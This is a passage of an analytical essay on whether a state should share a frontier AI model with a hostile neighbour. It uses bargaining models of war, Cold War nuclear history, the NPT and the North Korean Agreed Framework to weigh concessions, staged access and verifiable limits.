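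Anderson was therefore wrong, and Stimson was right about the timing, though only just, since the test came at the very bottom of his range. Spying probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Even the scientists who thought the secret could not be kept tended to expect the Soviets to take longer. Their estimate was five to fifteen years, according to minutes of 23 October 1945 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

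The evidence about Stalin's intentions is less favourable to Stimson. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet programme, judges that Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb even if the Allies had taken Bohr's advice. Hiroshima had shown what the weapon could do, and a promise from Washington would not have removed the American ability to build more. James Chace was more hopeful about a later plan by Dean Acheson, who had supported Stimson in the Cabinet. In an essay reposted as Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), Chace suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. Nobody can test that claim, but the order of events in August 1945 counts against it, because Stalin committed himself to building a bomb before anyone had publicly refused him anything.

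Through spying, Stalin already knew what Bohr wanted the Allies to tell him, so their silence hid very little from him and showed him that they were keeping him out. Telling him early would have given away almost no secrets, and because the Allies believed the secret was safe, Stalin might have seen it as a real concession. It might have improved the first talks on control, even if it didn't stop the Soviet programme.

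Stimson's proposal to halt bomb production carried a larger risk than he admitted. He wrote that if the Soviets did not act in good faith, they might start producing bombs "a little sooner". But the United States could also have lost much of its head start if it had stopped production while Beria's committee kept working in secret. Without inspectors, it might not have learned of that work until the Soviets tested a bomb.

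### How large a first gift has to be

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought a state could begin to build trust without staking its safety on the result. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a method he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a modest concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival has promised, and invites the rival to reciprocate without insisting on it. If the rival does, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state answers in proportion, and it keeps the means to retaliate throughout. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science adviser, had designed a staged plan for Byrnes in November 1945. According to OSTI, countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists and, if that went well, exchange industrial knowledge. They would give up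 atomic weapons only at the end, with inspectors already in place.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a trial of methods like Osgood's. The evidence is encouraging but not decisive, because the two sides had been negotiating over a test ban for years and had nearly gone to war over Cuba the previous October. Kennedy's gesture may only have hastened an agreement that both already wanted.

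Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a concession shows a government wants peace only if a government planning to attack would be unwilling to make it. Friendly speeches don't show this, because both kinds of government can make them. The concession therefore has to be large, but still small enough that a trustworthy government can bear to see it exploited.

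Suppose the coast considers giving up a military advantage worth g units, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the hill government will exploit the gift. If it does not, the two sides end their arms race, which is worth 30 to a peaceful coast. A peaceful coast loses g only if the hill government exploits the gift, so it is willing to give when

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × g > 0

which means that g is below 45. A coast that was secretly planning an attack would miss the lost advantage in every case, because it meant to use it. In return, it would have a 60% chance of catching a trusting neighbour off guard, worth 40. It would make the gift only if

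0.6 × 40 − g > 0

which means that g is below 24. A gift between 24 and 45 therefore shows the hill government that the coast is peaceful. If the coast could not defend itself after losing more than 35, the useful range narrows to between 24 and 35.

Greater suspicion also lowers the upper end of the range. When the chance of exploitation is 70%, the smallest convincing gift is 12 and the largest that a peaceful coast would risk is just under 13. Above 75%, no gift works in this example, because any gift large enough to convince the hill government is larger than a peaceful coast would risk.

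A frontier model does not fit well into such a range. Its misuse could do far more harm than the coast can survive, and the coast cannot start small by handing over part of the weights. Hosted accounts for hospitals in the hills would be safe, but an aggressive coast could offer them too, so offering them would do little to win trust. The case for making the first concession does not require sharing the dangerous technology, and the minister would do better to begin with something else, such as withdrawing missiles from the border. Like Stimson's offer to stop production, that would give up an advantage without giving the other side a new weapon.

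A further difficulty is that, in Kydd's model, a gift from the coast reveals the coast's own intentions, while the coast is mainly worried about the hill government's. It learns about those only from what the hill government gives back. If the hill government would misuse the model out of fear, reassurance may lower m_T. If it would misuse the model to conquer the coast, it mainly learns from the gift that the coast is unlikely to strike first. Kydd thinks most of the mistrust in the early Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. He finds the successful case of reassurance in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that gave up a great deal.

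### Whether distrust breeds untrustworthiness

Stimson also claimed that distrust makes people behave worse. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a modest version of this claim in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students as a principal and an agent. The principal first chose whether to set a minimum transfer. The agent, who had 120 points, then decided how many to give the principal, who received double that amount. Agents said how much they would give with and without a minimum.

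When the principal could impose a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, the result reversed, and agents gave about 17 if left free and about 25 if the minimum was imposed, because it now compelled more giving than it discouraged. Most principals who could impose only 5 or 10 points chose not to. When Falk and Kosfeld imposed the minimum themselves, agents gave more than when a principal had chosen it, which suggests that agents were reacting more to the principal's distrust than to the limit.

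Later experiments weakened the finding. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times with 476 subjects. They found hidden costs, but these were mostly too small to outweigh the benefits of control. The costs did outweigh the benefits in an extension where the points earned no money, so people may resent distrust more readily when acting on the resentment loses them no money. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found smaller hidden costs when control was not aimed at one particular agent. A coast worried about this effect could put the same conditions on every foreign buyer.

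Even the original result would give Stimson only limited support. The students had no reason to fear each other, and the worst they could do was keep their points. Averages are also a poor guide to a technology that can cause mass harm. Requiring a gift of at least 5 points lowered the average gift but stopped anyone from giving nothing. A holder that fears a recipient will release a pathogen has to worry about the worst recipient, and may accept some resentment from the others in return for an effective limit.

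### What AI rivals could share more safely

The question for AI is whether rivals can share something useful that would do little damage if one of them acted in bad faith. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues check four areas of safety research for four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

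Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much compute a developer says it used to train a model. Developing such checks need not make any model more capable, but inspectors in a data centre may learn about its security, and a partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for guarding model weights, without revealing how they guard their own. However, governments may bend the standards to suit their industries.

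Infrastructure is harder to share because computing power provided for safety experiments can also be used to train a harmful model. Evaluations for biological or nuclear weapons can be even harder to share, since a good test of whether a model can help build such a weapon may contain information that a rival should not have.

The paper also gives a precedent for sharing a safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the gift was worth making because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had the links too. A hostile United States would have had the same reason to share them, so on Kydd's reasoning the Soviets could learn little about American intentions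 from the gift.

The same is probably true of much AI safety research. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation and leave its specific benefits to later work, so their ranking can show where a betrayal would do the least harm but not where cooperation would build the most trust. Scientists have cooperated anyway. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their work has no foreign co-author.

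## The case for giving way when war would cost more

The defence minister would hand over the model because he expects a war to do more harm. Preferring a bad settlement to a war is sound in most disputes between states, but it can fail when the dispute is over a technology that affects who would win the next war.

### Why a deal better than war usually exists

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives an example in which two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In whole dollars, each side could get anywhere from $31 to $69. This bargaining range exists because fighting would waste $40 that they could otherwise share.

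The two sides need not be evenly matched. If one has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other, and both prefer any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100. The weaker side gives up more than it would in an even match, but it still does better than by fighting. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that in the standard bargaining game, if each side knows the other's strength and resolve, a contented state would rather buy off a discontented one than fight it, however large the concession has to be.

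Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational rivals still go to war. The first is that each side has reasons to hide what it knows about its own strength and resolve, so the other may misjudge what it will accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would have reason to break it. Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne. Powell replies that the rivals could still draw lots, with the same odds as the war but none of the destruction. He argues that they fight because the loser might not accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

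The bargaining range therefore shows that some deal is better than war, but not that handing over the model is such a deal.

### How a weapon differs from money

If the coast gives the hill government medicines, the hill army will be about as strong next year as it is today, but a model that can find weaknesses in a port's software may make that army much stronger. The hill government can then demand more, and the coast will be less able to refuse.

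Fearon discusses the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

This can happen even if the hill government is honest. In Fearon's analysis, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and neither likes war. The promise fails because a stronger hill government would gain by asking for more, and the coast would then rather give way than fight. Fearon writes that a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. Since coercion counts as misuse, his argument implies that we should expect a kind of misuse even from a requester that never uses force.

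### Giving way a little at a time

Fearon's later paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), models this problem as a game between two states that divide a territory. Here the requester is the state that makes demands, and the holder is the state that answers them. The requester has a share x of the territory, and its chance of winning a war, p(x), never falls as its share grows. In each period it demands a new division. If the holder accepts, both enjoy their new shares until the next period, when the requester's chance of winning depends on its new share. If the holder fights, the odds still depend on the old division, because the requester has had no time to use the territory it demanded. War has costs for both sides, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently.

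In this game, war follows whenever the holder refuses. The game therefore fits only a dispute in which refusal is certain to bring war, which is what the defence minister fears.

Fearon finds that war never happens as long as p(x) is continuous, meaning that a small enough gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength. The requester can always find a demand that the holder slightly prefers accepting to fighting over, and the requester prefers making that demand to starting a war.

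Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the requester starts with 30%. A war does the holder c = 2 units of harm, where one unit is the value of having the whole territory for one period. Both sides value a benefit next period at δ = 0.9 times the same benefit now, so having the whole territory forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The requester can demand another c(1 − δ)² = 0.02 of the territory, or two percentage points, in each period. If territory had no effect on strength, the requester could demand c(1 − δ) = 0.20 of it at once, but could demand nothing more after that.

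The holder thus concedes much less each time if conceding will weaken it later. But after ten periods it has lost the same 20 points, and the demands continue until it has nothing left. Fearon uses the established term "salami tactics" for this because each slice is too small to be worth a war.

The defence minister would be right at every step that accepting the next slice leaves the coast no worse off than fighting, but he would end up giving away the whole country. At the start, the coast's prospects are worth 5 whether it fights (0.7 × 10 − 2) or gives up slice after slice. The requester, which makes all the demands, keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. The coast accepts this partly because it discounts the future, so a loss 25 periods away counts for only 7% of the same loss today. Citizens who expect to be alive then might want that loss to count for more.

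### Whether the demands ever stop

The demands can stop if extra territory adds little to military strength. Fearon calls this case defence-dominant, because even a fairly small state has a reasonable chance against a larger one. In the offence-dominant case, when territory is split almost evenly, a small gain greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

Suppose a war would lose the holder only half a period's benefit, and an even split of territory gives each side an even chance of winning. If each extra percentage point of territory adds half a percentage point to a side's chance of winning, the requester's share moves towards 60% from almost any starting point and stays there. As the holder gives up territory, its chance of winning falls more slowly than its share of territory, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains.

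If each percentage point of territory adds two points to the chance of winning, a requester that starts with 46% of the territory eventually gets everything, while one that starts with 44% has to make concessions itself until it has only about 5%. Each concession reduces the weaker side's strength by more than its territory, so it is even less able to resist the next demand. Fearon shows that the general pattern holds whoever makes the offers, as long as either side can always choose to fight and the territory keeps moving in one direction.

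A frontier model could favour either attack or defence, since it can find weaknesses in a port's software for an attacker or for the port's own engineers. Nuclear weapons may favour defence, at least between major powers. Fearon cites this common view without testing it. If this view is right, a coast with nuclear weapons could expect the demands to stop before it lost everything.

### When the holder would rather fight

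Everything so far assumes that strength changes gradually. Fearon also considers two states with a river halfway between their capitals. A state that gains a foothold on the far bank can conquer the rest, so giving up even a tiny piece of land there greatly changes the odds. The holder may then prefer war.

Handing over a complete set of model weights could have the same effect. Let p0 be the requester's chance of winning before the transfer and p1 its chance afterwards. For the holder, fighting now is worth

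(1 − p0)/(1 − δ) − c

which is the chance of winning times the value of having everything for good, minus the cost of the war. After the transfer, the requester will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves the holder with what fighting would be worth at the new odds, (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c. In return for the technology, the requester can offer at most the whole of the current period's benefit, which is 1. The transfer is therefore worth at most

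1 + δ[(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c]

to the holder. The holder fights if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and simplifying gives the condition for war:

δp1 − p0 > c(1 − δ)²

Fearon derived this condition in 1995 for a rival that is growing stronger anyway. Powell generalizes it to cases where the requester can also take a share of the current period's benefit. When that share is zero, the two conditions are the same.

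With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the right-hand side is 0.02. If the model would raise the hill army's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.50 at once, the left-hand side is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The coast then fights, because war is worth 5 to it and the transfer is worth at most 3.7. If the chance rises by the same amount in four equal steps, the left-hand side stays below 0.02 at each step, and the coast does not fight.

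| Change in the requester's chance of winning | δp1 − p0 | Does the holder fight? | Most the requester can take that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 at once | 0.15 | Yes | No share is low enough |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.015 | No | 5% |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.010 | No | 10% |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.005 | No | 15% |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 0 | No | 20% |

The steps work because the coast keeps most of the benefit while its strength declines. After the last step, the hill government can take 70% in every period. Four is the smallest number of steps that avoids war in this example, because the coast will accept a first step of at most about 5.6 percentage points.

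The single jump becomes acceptable if war is costly enough. The coast would have to expect a war to cost it more than 6, or three-fifths of the value of having everything for good. It would then rather enjoy one last period and surrender the rest than fight with a 70% chance of winning. (The formula itself no longer applies at such costs, because the requester cannot demand more than everything.)

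The jump also matters less if the hill army is already strong. If the army had a 70% chance of winning without the model, fighting would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the coast, no more than keeping everything for one period. The coast would then accept the transfer however much it strengthened the army. The defence minister's argument is strongest in this situation.

None of this includes the harm from a released pathogen or any other misuse beyond pressing the coast for concessions. The first of the four steps leaves the coast at most 0.05 better off than war, so it would prefer to fight if its expected loss from such misuse exceeded 5% of one period's benefit.

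### How secure the result is

The condition gives the requester all the bargaining power, because it makes each demand and the holder can only accept or fight. Powell works out what happens if the holder makes the offers instead. Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything in dispute and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present. The holder then keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, and it fights only if the concession would raise the requester's chance of winning by more than 0.25, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 would not be enough. The coast should therefore ask whether the hill government can impose its terms or would settle for something slightly better than war.

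Powell's general rule is that war becomes unavoidable when the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what each side could secure by fighting. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he admits that this seems to require a very large shift. A state that is losing power can usually make up part of the loss by spending more on its army. If the coast did this and held the hill army's chance of winning to 0.40 after the transfer, the left-hand side of the condition would fall from 0.15 to 0.06. That is still above 0.02, but a stronger response could bring it below.

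The outcome also depends on how much the requester can pay. Fighting is worth 1.3 more to the coast than the best offer the hill government can make out of one period's benefit. If a rich ally of the hill government paid the coast more than 1.3 in advance, the coast would accept the whole transfer at once. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as ways for a weaker party to offer more than it has.

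### When refusing also changes the odds

The same condition applies to the hill government if it expects to fall behind because the coast refuses to share its AI and keeps improving it.

Suppose the two armies are evenly matched today, and sole possession of the model would raise the coast's chance of winning to 70%. With the same δ and c, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the hill government. Waiting is worth only 1.9 even if the coast gives it all of the current period's benefit. The hill government will therefore attack unless something stops the shift, and the coast cannot prevent the attack by promising to be generous later.

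Theory supports giving way much better in this case. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by handing over some of its new strength, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. European diplomats once called this "compensation" and expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. If a limited transfer kept the two armies evenly matched, neither side would have a reason to fight before the odds changed.

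The transfer would have to match the coast's own gain fairly closely. If it were too small, the hill government would still expect to fall behind, and if it were too large, the coast would expect to fall behind instead.

Refusal can be expensive even without a war. Powell notes that most theories of war count the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Suppose refusing the hill government required extra defence spending of 0.3 in every period. Over the whole future that would be worth 3, compared with 2 for the cost of a war. The defence minister can fairly add this to the cost of refusing, provided he also adds to the cost of giving way what the coast would spend to defend itself against a hill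 army that has the model.

### Threats, bluffs and repeated demands

A common objection to giving way is that giving in to one threat encourages others. Suppose, on another invented scale, that the coast would lose 3 by meeting the demand and 5 by going to war. If meeting the demand made two other groups each 40 percentage points more likely to make the same demand, and the coast would give in to them too, its expected loss from giving way would rise to 3 + 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. War would then be the smaller loss, provided that fighting would discourage the other two groups.

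Fearon explains that reputation can matter this much because other governments do not know how much a leader minds the cost of war, so they look for clues in how that leader responds to each demand. A state may therefore fight a war it would otherwise avoid, to protect its reputation. The size of the effect depends on what the others learn. A much weaker group learns little about its own chances if the coast gives way to an army that everybody knows could destroy its cities, but it learns a great deal if the coast gives way to a vague warning from an envoy.

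The hill government itself may make further demands even if it has learned nothing about the coast's resolve. In Fearon's 1996 game, both sides know everything relevant from the start, and the demands continue because the balance of power allows them. Announcing that the coast will never give way again would not help, because the hill government can see that the next concession is not worth a war to the coast.

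The threat may also be a bluff. If the coast gives up 3 to avoid a war in which it would lose 5, it is assuming that the hill government would fight. Refusing loses less on average whenever the chance that the threat is genuine is below 60%. The hill government has good reason to sound determined whether or not it intends to fight, so the envoys' words are weak evidence.

Governments have underestimated a rival's willingness to fight both when dismissing its warnings and when refusing it concessions. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russia had refused to make real concessions to Japan because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance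 of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by revealing how it planned to win, because that would have weakened the plan.

Mobilising an army would be more convincing, because a bluffer would be less willing to do it. But mobilising can also make war more likely, so by the time the coast learns that the threat is real, it may be harder for either side to back down.

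The coast can still estimate what war would be worth to the hill government. With a 30% chance of winning and a cost of 2, fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, the same as permanently receiving 10% of the benefit. If the hill people already receive more than that and expect that to continue, threatening war makes little sense for them, though it may still make sense for their leaders. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a wasteful war if victory would improve its chance of staying in office.

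*War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's explanations for war, argues that they give necessary but not sufficient conditions for it. Whether a particular dispute ends in war then depends partly on chance, so even a good estimate will not show exactly when war would come. The cabinet can use the theory to see what would raise or lower w, the chance that refusal brings war, but cannot use it to calculate w.

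Some requesters want more than the holder would ever give. Powell reads British policy before the Second World War this way. During the 1930s Britain and France made growing concessions that they hoped would satisfy Germany. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that they could not satisfy him on terms they were willing to accept. Days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating him". Learning this had made war more likely, and it had also meant losing Czechoslovakia, which was itself a source of military strength. If the coast wants to find out whether the hill government can be satisfied, it would do better to offer land, money or medicine first.

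### Bargaining over power itself

The four-step example assumes that the coast can divide the transfer into small parts. It can do this with computing power, and to some extent with hosted access, but a set of weights is much harder to divide because it either works or does not. Even when a resource can be divided, a small addition may produce a jump in strength. For example, extra chips might make little difference until the hill government had enough to train a dangerous model of its own.

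Greater patience makes the steps smaller still. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9 and a war still costs 2, the largest first step the coast will accept falls from 5.6 percentage points to about a third of a point. This is partly because a one-off cost of 2 is small compared with a future now worth 100. But even if the war cost 20, the same fraction of the future as before, the limit would rise only to half a point.

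Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a state that is about to grow stronger would not give up some of its strength in advance, if that would prevent a war. In his two-period game, the two sides bargain over military resources as well as territory. A side that gives up resources in the first period cannot demand as much in the second, so its promise to limit its later demands becomes believable. Chadefaux proves that war then never occurs in this game, however large the original shift in power would have been.

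When it receives the model, the hill government could apply this idea by giving up the missiles that can reach the coastal cities. If the model would add 20 percentage points to its chance of winning and losing the missiles would subtract 20, that chance would stay at 0.30 and the coast would have no reason to fight. States have made similar bargains. Chadefaux cites demilitarised zones, the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and the 1987 treaty limiting American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

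The proof requires that the two sides can trade power in this way. Chadefaux notes that domestic politics and third parties, among other things, can prevent it. He also finds that Fearon's peaceful result can fail if one side values the future more than the other. An elected cabinet and a movement that has waited eighty years to return to its valleys may well value the future differently.

AI also fits poorly with an assumption of his basic game, that military resources bring no benefit of their own and the benefits add nothing to military strength. Cannons and farmland nearly fit that assumption. But the hill government wants a single model that can help design drugs and help make a pathogen, so the coast cannot hold back the military part and deliver the rest. Giving up missiles would not necessarily make up for the danger either, because an attacker does not need a missile to deliver a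 pathogen.

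## The case for trading technology for enforceable limits

Model weights can't usefully be handed over in parts, so the foreign minister would keep them on the coast and sell access to the model in stages. In the first year, hospitals in the hills get accounts on a version that refuses questions about pathogens and port software. If the hill government then lets inspectors into its data centres and they find nothing forbidden, its universities get accounts too, and its power companies get computing time the year after. In return, the hill government agrees not to train a frontier model of its own. Each stage is too small to suddenly change who would win a war, and the coastal government can stop after any of them.

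The bargain can work even if the coast does not trust the hill government, but only if the hill government prefers keeping it to breaking it in every year it lasts.

### What makes a condition hold

Suppose the hill government gets a benefit b each year under the bargain, and could gain an extra e each year by secretly breaking the limits. Each year the coast has a chance d of catching it. Once caught, the hill government loses its access and the gain from cheating, but it still gets a benefit of k a year from whatever it has already received. As before, it values next year's benefits at δ times this year's. It then does at least as well by keeping the limits if

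d(b − k) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ e

The left side is the chance of being caught times the value of what the hill government would lose from then on. With b = 10, k = 0, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, it comes to 18, so the bargain holds unless cheating is worth more than 18 a year. If the hill government could keep most of the benefit after a breach (k = 8), the left side would fall to 3.6. If it could keep all the benefit, as it could with a copy of the weights, the left side would be zero and any gain from cheating would end the bargain.

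The hill government has less to lose by cheating if the coast might cut off its access anyway. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the coast stops delivering for reasons of its own, such as an election. Multiplying δ by 0.8 accounts for this risk and lowers the left side in the first example from 18 to about 5.

Penalties such as sanctions would increase what a cheater loses. But a government that wants the model for one devastating attack may value that attack at 1,000, and no number of hospital accounts will outweigh it. The coast needs technical limits that make the attack impossible for such a government.

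### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The largest bargain of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their weapons. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it used its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In return, Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits them to negotiate towards disarmament.

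The United States and the Soviet Union at first focused on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. States without these weapons objected to a treaty that would permanently divide the world into two classes, and they won stronger promises of civilian help in the drafts of 1967 and 1968. The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a trade. He argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping the states that gave up weapons and was willing to help some states that stayed outside the treaty.

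If Swango is right, the early treaty gave its members little reason to comply, since a state could get much the same help without joining. But after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to sign.

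The treaty's inspections had a similar weakness, because for its first two decades inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a large secret programme, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol giving inspectors wider access in states that accept it. A member can also leave on three months' notice and keep its reactors and trained engineers. It is more likely to lose its fuel supply, because many countries with power reactors buy enriched uranium from abroad.

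In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb were protected by an ally that had one.

### When a leader gains by sharing

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager examine when two rivals would keep such a bargain without a government above them to punish a breach. They model a race in which new technologies benefit whoever develops them but create risks for everybody. The laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader sharing other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of being first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

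Suppose, as an invented example, that the hill government would gain 100 from being first to a decisive AI system, and the coast would lose 100. If the hill government races, it also gains 5 from ordinary discoveries along the way. If it agrees to stop, the coast shares older discoveries worth 25 to the hill government and loses 10 in business as a result.

| Hill government's lag | Its chance of winning a race | Its gain from racing | Its gain from the deal | Coast's expected loss in a race | Coast's cost of the deal | Result |
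|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 35 | 25 | 30 | 10 | Hill government refuses |
| 4 years | 15% | 20 | 25 | 15 | 10 | Both accept |
| 8 years | 4% | 9 | 25 | 4 | 10 | Coast refuses |

A group that is close behind would rather try to win than accept limits, and a leader that is far ahead has no reason to share its technology. Even with the hill government eight years behind, the coast would still share if accidents in the hill government's laboratories would do the coast another 8 units of harm, because a race would then do it 12 units of harm in total.

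If the coast pays the hill government to stop its research, the hill government falls further behind each year. Once the hill government's chance of winning drops below 10%, the coast in this example would do better to stop paying. The hill government can foresee this, so it has reason to start racing while it still has a fair chance. The coast can foresee that too, so the deal may never begin. If the coast instead shares each discovery four years late, the gap stays at four years and the hill government can always threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager conclude that sharing technology can therefore work where a promise of payment is not credible, and that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

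The drawback for a worried coast is that the bargain lasts only as long as the hill government remains able to race. The bargain also assumes that the coast can share something other than the dangerous technology, much as the NPT offers power reactors to states that give up bombs. The hill government, however, is asking for a single model with both safe and dangerous uses, which the coast can separate only by controlling what each user may do with the model.

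The gap is also hard to measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between a leader and a follower in AI, uses two measures. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. The two can differ widely. Because Chinese companies gain from following American work, a calendar lag of six months could allow a halt of more than six months.

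### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit the treaty's inspectors until 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In May 1994 its engineers began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs, and the way the engineers removed them destroyed evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made earlier.

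That June the Clinton administration sought United Nations sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The Pentagon had prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders had told Clinton in May that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The book also reports that General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, thought a full-scale war could kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. The Americans expected to win, so in the terms of the coastal cabinet's rule, the chance of defeat (q) was small, but the cost of war (C) was enormous.

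On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements for South Korea, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had offered to freeze the programme if talks resumed. Kim died in July, but his government kept negotiating and signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

North Korea agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor and the plant that separated plutonium, and to stop building two larger reactors, all under IAEA inspection. The United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors to be built, with a target date of 2003. Such reactors are harder to make bombs with unnoticed by inspectors, and they need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad. Until the first one was running, the United States would arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel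 oil a year. It also promised to move towards normal diplomatic and economic relations and to give a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

The negotiators put the riskiest deliveries last. North Korea would receive the key nuclear parts of the new reactors only after it had satisfied inspectors about its past plutonium production. In return, it could wait until the new reactors were complete to finish dismantling its old facilities.

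#### What each side delivered

North Korea kept the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years. Inspectors lived near the site, and American technicians helped seal the 8,000 rods in canisters. The two larger reactors, if finished, could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But by the late 1990s North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The framework had committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment.

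The United States and its partners delivered the oil, often late. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal and resisted paying for it. South Korea and Japan bore most of the cost of the reactors. The builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, a few months before one reactor was originally due to be finished. Washington lifted some sanctions in 2000 but never established normal relations.

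In October 2002 American envoys in Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. They reported that a senior official had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. In November the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. It then restarted the reactor and said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

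#### Two readings of the failure

Many American conservatives concluded that North Korea had never meant to give up the bomb. In their view, it accepted the oil in exchange for a plant that inspectors were already watching, then started again somewhere they were not watching. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall containing what its engineers said were 2,000 working centrifuges. This suggests that it was serious about enrichment, but does not show how far the programme had got by 2002.

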